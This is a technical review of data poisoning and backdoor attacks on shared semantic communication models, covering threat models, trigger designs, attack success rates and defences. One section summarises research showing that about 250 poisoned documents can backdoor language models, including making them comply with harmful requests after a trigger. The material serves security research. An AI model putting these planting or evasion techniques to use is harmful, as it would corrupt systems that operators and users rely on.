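# Poisoning of shared semantic models in multi-agent communication: attacks, effects on decisions, and defences

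## What a shared semantic model is and how it is trained

Semantic communication is a method of sending data in which learned models extract the content a receiver's task needs and transmit only that. A conventional radio link, by contrast, is designed to deliver every bit of a photograph intact. Usually, one neural network, the encoder, turns the data into a compact signal, and another, the decoder, turns the received signal back into data or directly into a label such as "car". Several devices, robots or programs (called agents) often rely on the same encoder, decoder and store of facts, which together form a shared semantic model. The model learns its behaviour from training data, so anyone who corrupts that data may change what all the agents send, receive and act on.

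*Transferable Deployment of Semantic Edge Inference Systems via Unsupervised Domain Adaption* (Jiao, Bi and colleagues, 2025) models several roadside cameras that view one object from different angles and report to an edge server, a nearby computer with far more processing power. Sending raw video from all the cameras at once would congest the radio link and delay the result, so each camera runs an encoder on its own picture and sends a short list of numbers, called features. The server joins the lists, runs a decoder over them and outputs one result, such as "black car". The server never receives the pictures, so nobody there can check the result against them.

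### From camera to decision

The encoder is a function $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ that turns a camera's picture $s$ into the signal to transmit, $x = f(s;\theta)$. Jiao and colleagues split the encoder into two networks, one that extracts features and one that compresses them and prepares them for the radio. Many other designs use joint source-channel coding (JSCC), which trains a single encoder-decoder pair to both compress the data and withstand channel noise. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, test severe compression, with one transmitted symbol for every twelve image values, so a small colour picture of 3,072 values is sent as 256 symbols.

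The signal then crosses the channel:

$$y = Hx + n$$

Here $H$ is the channel gain, which describes how the path weakens and distorts the signal, $n$ is random noise, and $y$ is what the receiver gets. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, expressed in decibels, so 0 dB means equal power and 20 dB means the signal has 100 times the power of the noise. Jiao and colleagues give each camera its own channel. In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026), two transmitters send at once, and every decoder at the receiver works from the same combined signal, $y = h_1x_1 + h_2x_2 + n$.

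The receiver passes $y$ to a decoder that rebuilds the picture, a classifier that names what is in it, or both. The arrangement of these two parts affects security. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the decoder rebuilds an image and a later step extracts its meaning, so a false image leads to a false label. Sagduyu and colleagues instead run the picture decoder and the label classifier side by side on $y$, so the label can be wrong while the picture looks right. The downstream decision is whatever follows from the output, whether a classification, an alarm, a diagnosis or a control action.

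Encoder and decoder have to learn together, since a signal is only useful to a decoder that matches it. Wan and colleagues treat the channel as a fixed layer in the middle of one long network, so that an error at the receiver's output can flow back through $H$ and adjust the encoder too. Training repeats this adjustment until a score called the loss stops falling. Wei and colleagues use a loss with two parts:

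$$L = \sigma L_{\mathrm{CE}} + (1-\sigma)L_{\mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad 0 \le \sigma \le 1$$

The classification error $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ (cross-entropy) is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The reconstruction error $L_{\mathrm{MSE}}$ is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. Moving $\sigma$ from near 0 to near 1 shifts the priority in training from accurate reconstruction to correct labels.

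Sagduyu and colleagues add two standard measures of image quality to their loss. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error in decibels, as $10\log_{10}(L_{\max}^2/\mathrm{MSE})$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest possible pixel value. A higher PSNR means less distortion. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images by brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. The unattacked models of Wan and colleagues reach about 46 dB PSNR on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures, and about 34 dB on the larger photographs of ImageNet, with one symbol for every four image values.

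Each part of such a loss compares an output with a target that someone supplied. If some of the targets are false, training fits the model to those too, which is all that data poisoning requires.

### How one model comes to serve many agents

Sharing one semantic model among many agents avoids training a separate model for every pair. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks*, contrast paired semantic communication, between two agents, with networked semantic communication, among many. They point out that training takes heavy computing and large labelled datasets, and that a model typically suits one task and one pair of devices. They describe the growth in these requirements as exponential, but it is quadratic if the requirements are proportional to the number of pairs, since $N$ agents form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. Even so, 100 agents would need 4,950 pairwise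 models.

Meng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications*, describe how a shared semantic model could reach its users. A cloud server trains a large model on data from many places and passes it to edge servers. The edge servers retrain it for local conditions, exchange whole models or parts of them, and jointly train a shared version. Sensors and other small devices cannot retrain models, so they request or subscribe to a finished one and load it. When conditions change, a request for an update restarts the process.

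The joint stage is often federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send model updates to a server that combines them, for instance by averaging. Wei and colleagues describe a more direct method in which a central operator pretrains the model on an initial dataset, users upload their own data, and the operator retrains the model on these uploads before deploying it.

Retraining is hard to avoid because cameras at a new junction see a different background, and a new building in the signal's path changes the channel. Jiao and colleagues find that a model can lose much of its accuracy when an operator moves it unchanged to a new site, and labelling fresh data at every site takes time and labour. Their method adapts the old model to unlabelled pictures from the new site, partly by treating the model's own predictions as provisional labels, and then uses the adapted model as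 a teacher for a second model suited to the local channel. It beat the best competing method by 7.09% in accuracy when channel conditions were similar, and by 21.33% when the new site's SNR was 25 dB worse. The experiments did not test attacks, but a method that trains on an old model's predictions could plausibly carry that model's faults to the new site.

### Who can interfere, and with how much access

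An outsider, who has no role in training, can still plant false material in a public dataset or a publicly editable store of facts, or place objects in front of a camera whose pictures are later used for training. An outsider with a transmitter can also add a signal to the channel, but this affects the model's parameters only if training uses signals received over the air.

A participant, such as a user who uploads labelled pictures or an edge server that contributes to federated learning, has a legitimate part in the process. Meng and colleagues note that nobody releases the participants' training samples for a trusted authority to check, so the server receives an update without the data behind it. A training contractor chooses the data and the loss, builds the model for somebody else, and hands it over. A server operator, or an intruder on the server, can alter the combined model directly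 or swap parts of it during delivery. Meng and colleagues call such a swap model slice forgery, in which the device runs parameters that the attacker trained beforehand.

These positions give three levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | Training examples, and sometimes their labels | An outsider whose material enters the dataset; a user who uploads data |
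| Model updates | The parameters or gradients that one participant sends | A participant in federated learning |
| Training control | Data, labels, loss, training steps and final parameters | A training contractor; a server operator or intruder |

An attacker's access to the training process is separate from their knowledge of the model. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by knowledge in the usual way. White-box attackers know the model's design and parameters, gray-box attackers observe some internal signals, and black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs. A user who uploads data might know the whole model and still be unable to change the loss function.

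Experiments on semantic communication have mostly studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger is present. In an early example, *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks* (2022), the attacker adds triggers to a small share of the training samples and changes their labels. Wei and colleagues give the clearest case of an attacker who has access only to the data. Their attacker stamps a watermark on images of the handwritten digit 4, relabels them as 1 and adds them to the data that users upload, without changing the operator's loss or training code. The poisoned share of the training data runs from 5% to 50%. The upper end is generous to the attacker, since one user among thousands could hardly supply half of a dataset.

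Many other papers that use the term poisoning assume that the attacker controls training. Wan and colleagues give the attacker "full control over the training process" of an outsourced model, which the victim then receives. In *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the attacker acts through a third-party training service or modifies a finished model. Yang and colleagues say that earlier attacks on semantic communication used the same threat model. Their training loss has one term that preserves normal operation and three that serve the attack, which an attacker who can only upload pictures could not add.

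The attack that Sagduyu and colleagues describe requires control over training as well as a radio. Its trigger is a weak radio waveform, which an outsider with an antenna could add. But during the poisoned training steps, the procedure also replaces the second transmitter's correct label with the attacker's choice, while keeping the first transmitter's objective clean. An outsider could not make that change, because it happens inside the receiver's training code.

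When an experiment gives the attacker control of training, its success rate indicates the risk of buying a model from a dishonest supplier. It does not show what a malicious uploader could achieve against a hospital or factory that trains its own model. The defences also differ, because an operator who retrains on uploads can inspect them, while the buyer of a finished model may have no training set to inspect.

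Attackers can also leave training alone and tamper with what a finished model receives. The parameters $\theta$ then stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$, within some permitted set $S$, that makes the task error $\ell$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(s+\delta),\, l\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ now stands for the whole trained system and $l$ is the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues class this as an inference-time threat and poisoning as a training-time threat. Poisoning changes $\theta$ itself, so the damage travels with every copy of the model and lasts until somebody replaces or repairs it. A backdoor involves both moments. Somebody plants it in training, and a trigger activates it later. In most designs the attacker has to insert that trigger, although Wan and colleagues use channel conditions that can also arise by themselves, such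 as the scattered reflections of a dense city.

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen result. Papers define that result differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Sagduyu and colleagues count false labels from the receiver's own classifier, while Wan and colleagues pass the rebuilt image to a separate classifier. Yang and colleagues count a success when the rebuilt image's similarity to the attacker's target, measured by SSIM, passes a threshold. They set the threshold at the mean similarity to the target over 1,000 harmless transmissions, minus three standard deviations. As printed, this rule would count nearly every harmless output as a successful attack. They probably meant plus three standard deviations, but the printed rule is a reason to treat their success rates with caution.

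### The surveys as maps of the threats

Recent surveys classify threats in different ways. Meng and colleagues classify them by life-cycle stage, from training through model transfer to message transmission, while Guo and colleagues use the control, semantic transmission and sensing layers of a multi-agent network. The surveys also differ on what a knowledge base is. Meng and colleagues apply the term to trained models and their data, so their heading "knowledge base poisoning" covers data poisoning, the poisoning of model updates and backdoors. *Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it more narrowly, for a store of domain knowledge and context that sender and receiver consult. The narrower sense is more useful because a false entry in a knowledge graph and a corrupted model parameter need different repairs.

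Zhang and colleagues compare seven earlier surveys, from 2023 to 2025, by whether they discuss threats to the learned model, the wireless channel, shared knowledge, the interpretation of messages, and inference across a network of agents. They credit only the survey by Guo and colleagues with discussing networked inference, which includes the spread of one poisoned model among many agents. The comparison is somewhat ungenerous, because Zhang and colleagues credit their own survey with all five topics but do not credit Guo and colleagues with discussing shared knowledge, even though that survey mentions the poisoning of knowledge bases. But the earlier surveys do say little about many-agent effects, and the experiments have the same gap, since a typical test involves one sender and one receiver.

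### Why encryption and error checks can all pass

Suppose a roadside camera runs an encoder with a backdoor triggered by a sticker on a vehicle. When the camera photographs a black car with the sticker, the encoder produces features that represent an empty road. The camera encrypts those features, attaches a code that proves its identity, and transmits the message. At the server, the identity check succeeds because the message came from that camera, and the error-detecting code matches because no bit changed on the way. Decryption recovers exactly the features that the camera encrypted, so the server decodes them as an empty road.

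All these checks compare the data received with the data sent, not the result with the actual road. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that such failures can occur while packet delivery and bit error rates stay within acceptable bounds, and Chen and colleagues warn that link-level measurements may not reveal a manipulated meaning. The fault can also be in the decoder, which may receive correct features and output a wrong label. Encrypting the uploads or the federated updates does not help if the sender is the attacker, because encryption protects poisoned data in transit just as it protects clean data.

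Analog semantic systems map features directly to continuous signal values, so there may be no bit sequence for an error check to examine. Digital systems first convert the features into bits or symbols, which makes conventional cryptography easier to apply. Some use a codebook, a shared list of standard feature vectors, and send only the index of the nearest entry. Chen and colleagues point out that the receiver can systematically misread messages if the codebook is poisoned or the two ends hold different versions. This can happen even when the index arrives without bit errors.

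### Deployment and standards in 2026

Semantic communication of pictures, speech or sensor readings is still limited to research, trials and preliminary standards work. Guo and colleagues cite a field test in which researchers achieved what they considered 6G transmission capabilities over existing 4G links. *Toward Deployable Semantic Communication in 6G* (Zheng, 2026), presented at an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) conference in July 2026, still treats deployment as a problem to solve.

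Specialists have not agreed on what the term covers. Next G Alliance's *Technology Roadmap Working Group* describes a panel on which some experts wanted to avoid the word "meaning" and define the field by the receiver's task. The panel also treated joint training of compression, channel coding and inference as one valid approach, not a requirement. Most attacks in the research literature target jointly trained systems.

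ITU-T, the ITU's standards arm, is preparing a technical report on connected devices and smart cities, *Requirement and Architectural Analysis for Semantic Communication Services* (2026). The report reached a new draft at a Geneva meeting in May. The ITU-T work programme lists it as under study, with medium priority and a target of the fourth quarter of 2026. It will inform later standards but will not itself bind manufacturers.

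Mobile networks follow specifications from 3GPP, the partnership that wrote those for 4G and 5G. 3GPP (2026) completed its study of 6G use cases in March, and AI was one of the two most debated topics. Chen (2026) reports in *3GPP sets 6G Release 21 timeline* that 3GPP fixed the timetable for Release 21, the first official 6G release, in June. The main study of 6G radio continues, according to Microwave Journal. The starting point is conservative, as 3GPP has already made 5G technologies the foundation of the 6G air interface, according to *Building the 6G standard* by Montojo (2026), Qualcomm's vice president for technical standards.

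Learned encoder-decoder pairs are much closer to standardisation for a less ambitious task, compressing reports on the state of the radio channel. A phone sends these reports regularly so that the network can aim and shape its transmissions, but they take up capacity. RCR Wireless News' *3GPP Release 20* describes work on specifications for compressing them with "two-sided models", in which a neural network at one end encodes the report and a matching one at the other end decodes it. For 6G, the wireless research company Ofinno reports that a 3GPP meeting discussed the assumptions for evaluating AI-based joint source-channel coding for the same task. *Towards Native AI in 6G Standardization (2025)*, a roadmap for bringing semantic communication into the standards, also uses channel reports as its case study.

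These channel reports carry radio measurements, not users' pictures. A poisoned model might make the network aim its antennas badly for some phones, but it could not hide a car or a tumour. The antenna risk is an inference from the structure the two technologies share. The poisoning experiments on semantic communication use image datasets in simulation and have not measured it.

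## How poisoned training examples change a receiver's classifications

A classifier uses labelled examples to learn the boundary between categories, so an attacker who supplies some of the examples can move that boundary. For example, a receiver might sort sensor readings into "normal" and "fault" by averaging the examples of each class and choosing the class with the nearer average. If 90 normal examples all read 0 and the fault examples all read 10, the boundary is at 5. If an attacker then adds ten examples that read 20 and are labelled "normal", the normal average rises to 2, the boundary moves to 6, and a fault that reads 5.5 is now classified as normal.

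In general, $m$ false readings of value $v$ among $n$ normal readings of 0 move the boundary by

$$\Delta b = \frac{mv}{2(n+m)}$$

More genuine data therefore weakens the attack. With 900 normal readings instead of 90, the same ten false ones would move the boundary only to 5.11. But an attacker can also use fewer, larger false readings. A single false reading of 200, added to the original 90 normal ones, moves the boundary to 6.10, slightly further than ten readings of 20, unless a range check rejects it as implausible.

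In a semantic system, training adjusts the encoder as well as the classifier's decision boundary. *Will 6G be Semantic Communications?* (2024) warns that poisoning can bias the encoder's features and so cause errors at several decoders at once. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it, since its demonstration uses inputs altered after training.

### What the attacker controls and what an inspector sees

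The ten readings of 20 cause indiscriminate damage, meaning they make the classifier worse for everybody without further action from the attacker. They are also easy to notice, because the values are out of range and a test on trustworthy data would reveal the missed faults.

In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels of the readings. Relabelling ten real faults as "normal" raises the normal average to 1 and the boundary to 5.5. The shift is smaller than with invented readings, but every value is plausible, and the only visible sign is that some readings do not fit their labels. Guo and colleagues use the term dirty-label poisoning for attacks that alter both the data and the labels, and they note that this mismatch makes such attacks easier to detect.

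Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled examples. If the attacker adds ten readings of 4.5, which really are normal, the boundary still moves to 5.225, and an inspector has no grounds for rejecting any of them. With pictures, the attacker changes the pixels slightly, so the label still matches the visible content. *CBV* (2026) describes such an attack on vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's model or training and publishes a dataset of natural-looking images for others to download. An operator who trains an encoder on public pictures faces the same risk. Checking labels would not detect the poisoning, which is one reason to compare the encoder's features with those of clean data, as Wei and colleagues do.

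A backdoor can leave performance on ordinary inputs unchanged. Suppose the sensor also reports a second number, which is always 0 in genuine readings. The attacker adds ten examples labelled "normal" in which the first number is 10 and the second is 30. This moves the normal average to (1, 3) and leaves the fault average at (10, 0). For genuine readings, the boundary stays at 5, so a test on clean data doesn't reveal the attack. But a fault of 10 that arrives with the second number set to 30 is closer to the normal average, so the receiver classifies it as normal.

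| Attack | What the attacker must control | What an inspector would see |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate damage | The content or labels of enough examples to affect the whole model | Odd values or labels, and lower accuracy on clean data |
| Label flipping | Labels only | Ordinary data with wrong labels |
| Clean-label poisoning | Data only | Correct labels and natural-looking data |
| Backdoor | Some training examples, and usually the trigger later on | Normal accuracy on clean data; perhaps a repeated mark in the training set |

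The categories overlap because a backdoor can use false or correct labels. Most of the semantic communication experiments use false labels or directly replace the output the model should learn.

### The 2022 demonstration on handwritten digits

Yalin Sagduyu and three colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks*. They used MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An encoder reduces the 784 pixels of each image to 75 numbers and sends each number in one channel use, or transmission slot. The channel adds random noise, with a default signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. A decoder rebuilds the image, and a classifier then identifies the digit.

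In each training round, the encoder and decoder learn to reduce the reconstruction error, with a penalty if the classifier's error exceeds a threshold. The classifier then trains again on the newly reconstructed images. False labels can therefore affect the encoder and decoder as well as the classifier.

The attacker draws a small plus sign near a corner of some images of a 4 by setting nine pixels to full brightness, and changes their labels to 9. After training, the attacker draws the same plus sign on new images of a 4. The study measures four probabilities:

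- $p_A$, the attack success rate, is the probability that the poisoned system reads a 4 with the plus sign as a 9.
- $p_{UN}$ is the probability that it correctly reads a 4 without the plus sign.
- $p_U$ is the probability that it correctly reads any unmarked digit.
- $p_{NA}$ is the accuracy of a system that nobody has poisoned, as a benchmark.

A successful and well-hidden attack needs a high $p_A$, with $p_{UN}$ and $p_U$ close to $p_{NA}$. Repeating the attack with other pairs of digits in place of 4 and 9 gave success rates from 79.92% to 99.21%, with an average of 90.42%. The plus sign had little effect when the training data contained no poison, so the resemblance between a 4 and a 9 does not by itself explain the result.

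The 2022 study uses a default poisoning ratio of 25% and defines the ratio as the share of training samples that the attacker poisons. But the attacker marks only images of the digit under attack, 4, which make up about a tenth of MNIST. Since the experiments use ratios as high as 50%, the ratio is probably the share of 4s that are poisoned. If so, the default attack poisons about 1,500 of the 60,000 training images, or 2.5%. Higher ratios made the attack more successful but reduced accuracy on unmarked digits, especially 4s, and the researchers judged about 25% to be a good compromise for the attacker.

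The main finding is that a better connection helps the attacker as well as the user. Attack success rose as the SNR went from 0 to 10 dB and as the number of channel uses went from 25 to 100. The plus sign is part of the picture, so it has to survive compression and noise before the classifier can react to it, and a better connection preserves it more clearly. More channel uses improved the ordinary accuracy of an unpoisoned system only slightly, but raised attack success much more.

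### Does a weaker signal protect the receiver?

The researchers concluded that an operator should lower the transmit power and the number of channel uses to a level that weakens the attack but keeps ordinary accuracy high. Yang and colleagues ran the best later test of this advice, comparing the 2022 attack with newer ones. They adapted it to make the receiver rebuild a picture chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 20% of the training data and compared a good channel (25 dB) with a poor one (5 dB). The table shows the results for a standard JSCC system. SemBugger, their own attack, also changes the rebuilt picture.

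| Measure | MNIST, 25 dB | MNIST, 5 dB | CIFAR-10, 25 dB | CIFAR-10, 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the adapted 2022 attack | 85.76% | 76.39% | 86.68% | 71.46% |
| Success of SemBugger | 99.92% | 97.47% | 99.91% | 94.08% |
| Image quality without any attack (PSNR) | 36.47 dB | 21.47 dB | 31.15 dB | 14.15 dB |

On MNIST, the poor channel reduced the older attack's success rate by about nine percentage points and the newer one's by less than three. It also lowered the PSNR of every honest user's images by 15 dB, which means that the mean squared error grew about 32-fold. The exact success rates may be wrong because the printed rule for counting successes is doubtful, as noted earlier. The loss of image quality does not depend on that rule, and it far outweighs the small reduction in attack success.

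The loss is smaller when the receiver needs only a label. With a classifier added, the unattacked JSCC system of Yang and colleagues still correctly identified 93.28% of MNIST digits at 5 dB, even though the pictures were poor. Classifiers correctly identified about 99.7% of digits sent at 15 dB through the unattacked system of Wan and colleagues, although the two systems differ in design. A loss of around six percentage points might be acceptable if it stopped the attack, but the adapted 2022 attack would still work about three times in four.

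Compressing images into fewer channel uses does little to stop the attacks either. When Yang and colleagues compressed images to one-twelfth of their size, SemBugger still succeeded more than 88% of the time for each of its targets. At the same compression, the attack by Wan and colleagues still succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, while the image quality of their unattacked system was about 7 dB lower than with compression to one-quarter.

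Lowering the power is harmful against some triggers. Wan and colleagues trained one system to work normally at 20 dB and to produce the attacker's image at 0 dB, so noise is the trigger. An operator who lowered the power far enough would activate the backdoor without the attacker doing anything.

The over-the-air attack that Sagduyu and colleagues published in 2026 presents a related problem, because it succeeds more often when the trigger waveform is strong relative to the legitimate signal. If the legitimate transmitters reduce their power by 10 dB and the attacker does not, the trigger becomes 10 dB stronger relative to their signal. The experiments held the SNR at 20 dB and did not test this case, but the calculation suggests that the original advice depends on the trigger being inside the picture, where it weakens along with the rest of the signal.

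That attack also affected classification narrowly. It forced the second transmitter's pictures into one chosen category, while the first transmitter's pictures landed in that category only about 10% of the time, as they would by chance. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 0.07% across all the settings tested. If the waveform arrives at a different offset from the one used in training, the attack's success rate drops almost to chance, but the attacker can largely fix this by varying the offset during training. With a trigger at one-tenth of the signal power and poison in 10% of training steps, training over ten possible offsets kept 91.52% of the original success rate.

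### How much poison is enough?

Studies of semantic communication differ widely on how much training data an attacker must poison. In tests by Yang and colleagues, poisoning 5% of the data gave a success rate of about 50% at 25 dB and 30% at 5 dB. A poor channel therefore reduces the attack's success more when little of the data is poisoned, which is the best evidence for the 2022 advice. Wan and colleagues, by contrast, needed to poison only 1% for a success rate of at least 99.9% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the strength of their trigger to noise affecting every transmitted symbol, whereas a mark in a corner affects only part of the picture. In one comparison at 1%, a conventional pixel patch succeeded 93.31% of the time and the channel trigger 100%.

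These low rates come from attackers who control training. Wan and colleagues insert poison into every batch, the small group of images used for one adjustment of the model. With 128 images in a batch, a 1% rate means about one poisoned image per batch. If the batches are reshuffled between passes through the data, different images carry the poison on each pass. A user who uploads 500 poisoned images once cannot control how they are distributed across batches or change which images are poisoned on each pass.

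For large language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

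Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and when they fine-tuned an already trained model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They suspect that an attack's success depends on how many separate training steps include poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, which supports this explanation. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

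In the boundary example, by contrast, ten times as much honest data cut the damage to about a tenth, because the honest and false readings both affected where the same boundary fell. A backdoor trigger rarely appears in clean data, so few honest examples contradict it.

When the aim is indiscriminate damage, the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with a share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

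$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

In a smoothly behaved model, the exponent $a$ should be 2. A small amount of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and because the error on clean data is flat around its minimum, it grows with the square of that shift. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

Halder and colleagues explain how this could happen with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A rule that limits the influence of extreme examples keeps out poison but also discards some of that information. In their model, damage scales with the share of poison raised to the power $q/(q+2)$ when the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and $2-2/q$ when data are plentiful, where a smaller $q$ means more extreme examples. For $q=3$, cutting the share of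 poison to a tenth leaves about 25% of the damage in the first case and 5% in the second. Dilution thus works best when there is plenty of data for the size of the model. It remains a hypothesis that real language models behave the same way.

At the other extreme, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single example can be enough. Their proof for linear classifiers uses the same exchange of size for number as the single reading of 200. The attacker picks a random direction in which the clean examples barely extend, and adds one very large example along it, with the desired label. Let $r$ be the length of that example, $R$ the maximum length of a clean one, $n$ the number of clean examples and $C$ the weight that training gives to errors. If no clean example has more than a fraction $\tau$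 of its length in the chosen direction, the attack works when

$$r\,(Cr - Cn\tau R) > 1$$

$Cr$ is how strongly the poisoned example pulls on the classifier, and $Cn\tau R$ is the most that all the clean examples together can pull the other way. The required length therefore grows with the size of the dataset. With 10,000 clean examples and $\tau = 0.1$, the poisoned example must be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one.

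That is a worst case. In experiments on datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% success with far smaller examples, but they did not study whether a filter would catch them. Image pixels have a fixed range, so a simple range check would reject the most extreme examples. The proof rules out a universal minimum number of poisoned examples, but it does not show that one normal-looking picture could compromise a semantic encoder.

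Tests on other image models suggest that larger amounts are needed. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three image triggers on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and none of them worked when 0.1% of the training samples were poisoned. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers that performed poorly at 1% all became reliable at about 5%. But these tests changed the share of poisoned samples without separately changing the amount of clean data, so they don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned samples made the difference. The semantic communication experiments have the same limitation.

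The figure of 250 may not apply to semantic encoders. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and the smallest language model in the poisoning tests had 600 million parameters. The layer sizes in the 2022 study imply a system of roughly 400,000 parameters, and the 2026 system of Sagduyu and colleagues has 53.5 million. A trigger phrase also reaches a language model intact, whereas a mark in a picture has to survive compression and noise. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, poisoning 5% of the data, or 2,000 images, gave a success rate of only about half, although their attack has the harder task of producing four different target pictures.

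However, encoders usually train on the same data many times (100 times in the 2026 system), so each poisoned image is used in many training steps. This would help the attacker if Souly and colleagues are right about the mechanism. A direct test would hold the number of poisoned images at, say, 500 while increasing the number of clean ones from 50,000 to several million. Without such a test, an operator has no good basis for assuming that more uploads from honest users will dilute a backdoor.

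## Backdoors that change the reconstructed message

An operator who doubts a label can usually check it against the reconstructed image. In the two-transmitter system of Sagduyu and colleagues, for example, the image was rebuilt correctly and could reveal that the label was false. A backdoor that changes the reconstructed image removes this check. The receiver gets a clear image of something that was not in front of the camera, so even a perfect classifier gives the wrong answer about the scene.

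The error carries over to every later task that uses the image, and extra checks at the receiver may not help. Suppose a server runs three classifiers on each image and takes a majority vote. If each errs independently on 5% of images, the majority errs on about 0.7%. But if the image itself is false, all three can work perfectly and still agree on the wrong answer. Wan and colleagues expect the damage to reach face recognition and object detection too. They also describe, but did not test, a medical scan that arrives with its tumour hidden.

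The false image has to be believable. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Semantic-Symbol Reconstruction in Semantic Communications* (Zhou, Hu and Qian, 2024) describes an attack that makes the receiver show a handwritten 5 in place of a photograph. Anyone watching the screen would notice the substitution, although a program that reads only the label might not.

### The common training objective

These attacks train one model to do two jobs. Let $f_\theta(s,c)$ be the picture that the whole system, with parameters $\theta$, rebuilds when a sender transmits picture $s$ over a channel in condition $c$. The attacker looks for parameters that solve

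$$\min_\theta\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(f_\theta(s,c),\,s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[d(f_\theta(T(s,c)),\,t)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance between two pictures, usually the mean squared error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The term with $s$ as its target is the ordinary reconstruction error. Keeping it low means that pictures without the trigger are still reconstructed accurately, so nobody has a reason to suspect the model. In the other term, $T$ is the trigger, which can alter the picture or the channel, and $t$ is the output the attacker wants. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the attack counts relative to ordinary reconstruction.

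Wan and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to the poisoning rate $P$. An attacker can get the same weighting without changing the loss function by adding a trigger to the input of a share $P$ of the training examples and setting their target to $t$. The average loss over the dataset then equals $(1-P)$ times the average honest error plus $P$ times the average attack error.

The decoder can do both jobs only if the trigger recognisably changes the received signal. If triggered and honest transmissions produced the same received signal, the decoder would have to give the same output for both, and the blend $(1-\alpha)s+\alpha t$ would minimise the weighted squared error. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the receiver would see the honest picture with the attacker's picture faintly overlaid.

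In a follow-up, *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks on Semantic Symbols in Semantic Communications*, Zhou, Hu and Qian treat normal performance as a constraint rather than as a term in the attacker's objective. The attacker minimises the attack error while raising the error on clean images by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ and changing no pixel by more than $\delta$.

They also explain why a picture is harder to change than a label. To change a label, the attacker only has to move the classifier's output across a boundary, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 values that must all come out close to the target. This requires larger changes inside the model, so a faint trigger that suits the clean model may no longer suit the poisoned one. Their method therefore adjusts the trigger and the model in turn.

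### Four choices of trigger and output

Four published designs differ mainly in their choice of $T$ and $t$. The original attack is BASS (backdoor attack on semantic symbols), by Zhou and colleagues. *CSBA* (2024) describes a "covert semantic backdoor attack" on connected vehicles. Wan and colleagues designed the channel-triggered CT-BA, and Yang and colleagues designed SemBugger.

| Design | Trigger | What the attacker needs | What the receiver gets |
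|---|---|---|---|
| BASS | A visible square on the picture | Access to the training data at both ends, and to the sender's input during use | One fixed picture |
| CSBA | An object already in the scene | A way to plant the backdoor; no added mark during use | The real scene without that object |
| CT-BA | A noise level or a type of fading | Control of training; no access to the sender's input | One fixed picture |
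| SemBugger | A faint pattern at one of several strengths | Control of training, and access to the sender's input during use | A different fixed picture for each strength |

### Triggers that the attacker adds to the picture

Zhou and colleagues tested BASS on MNIST digits, with a white square in the upper left corner as the trigger, and on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a coloured square. They measured the PSNR between the receiver's output and the attacker's target image of a 5, averaged over channel SNRs from 1 to 13 dB, but did not report a success rate.

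On CIFAR-10, with one transmitted symbol for every four image values, this PSNR was 9.5 dB when they poisoned 1% of the training data and 30.7 dB when they poisoned 10%. The typical pixel error fell from about a third of the full brightness range to about 3%. The attack therefore failed at 1% and worked at 10%. On MNIST it worked at 1%, perhaps because a model trained on digits can already produce a 5.

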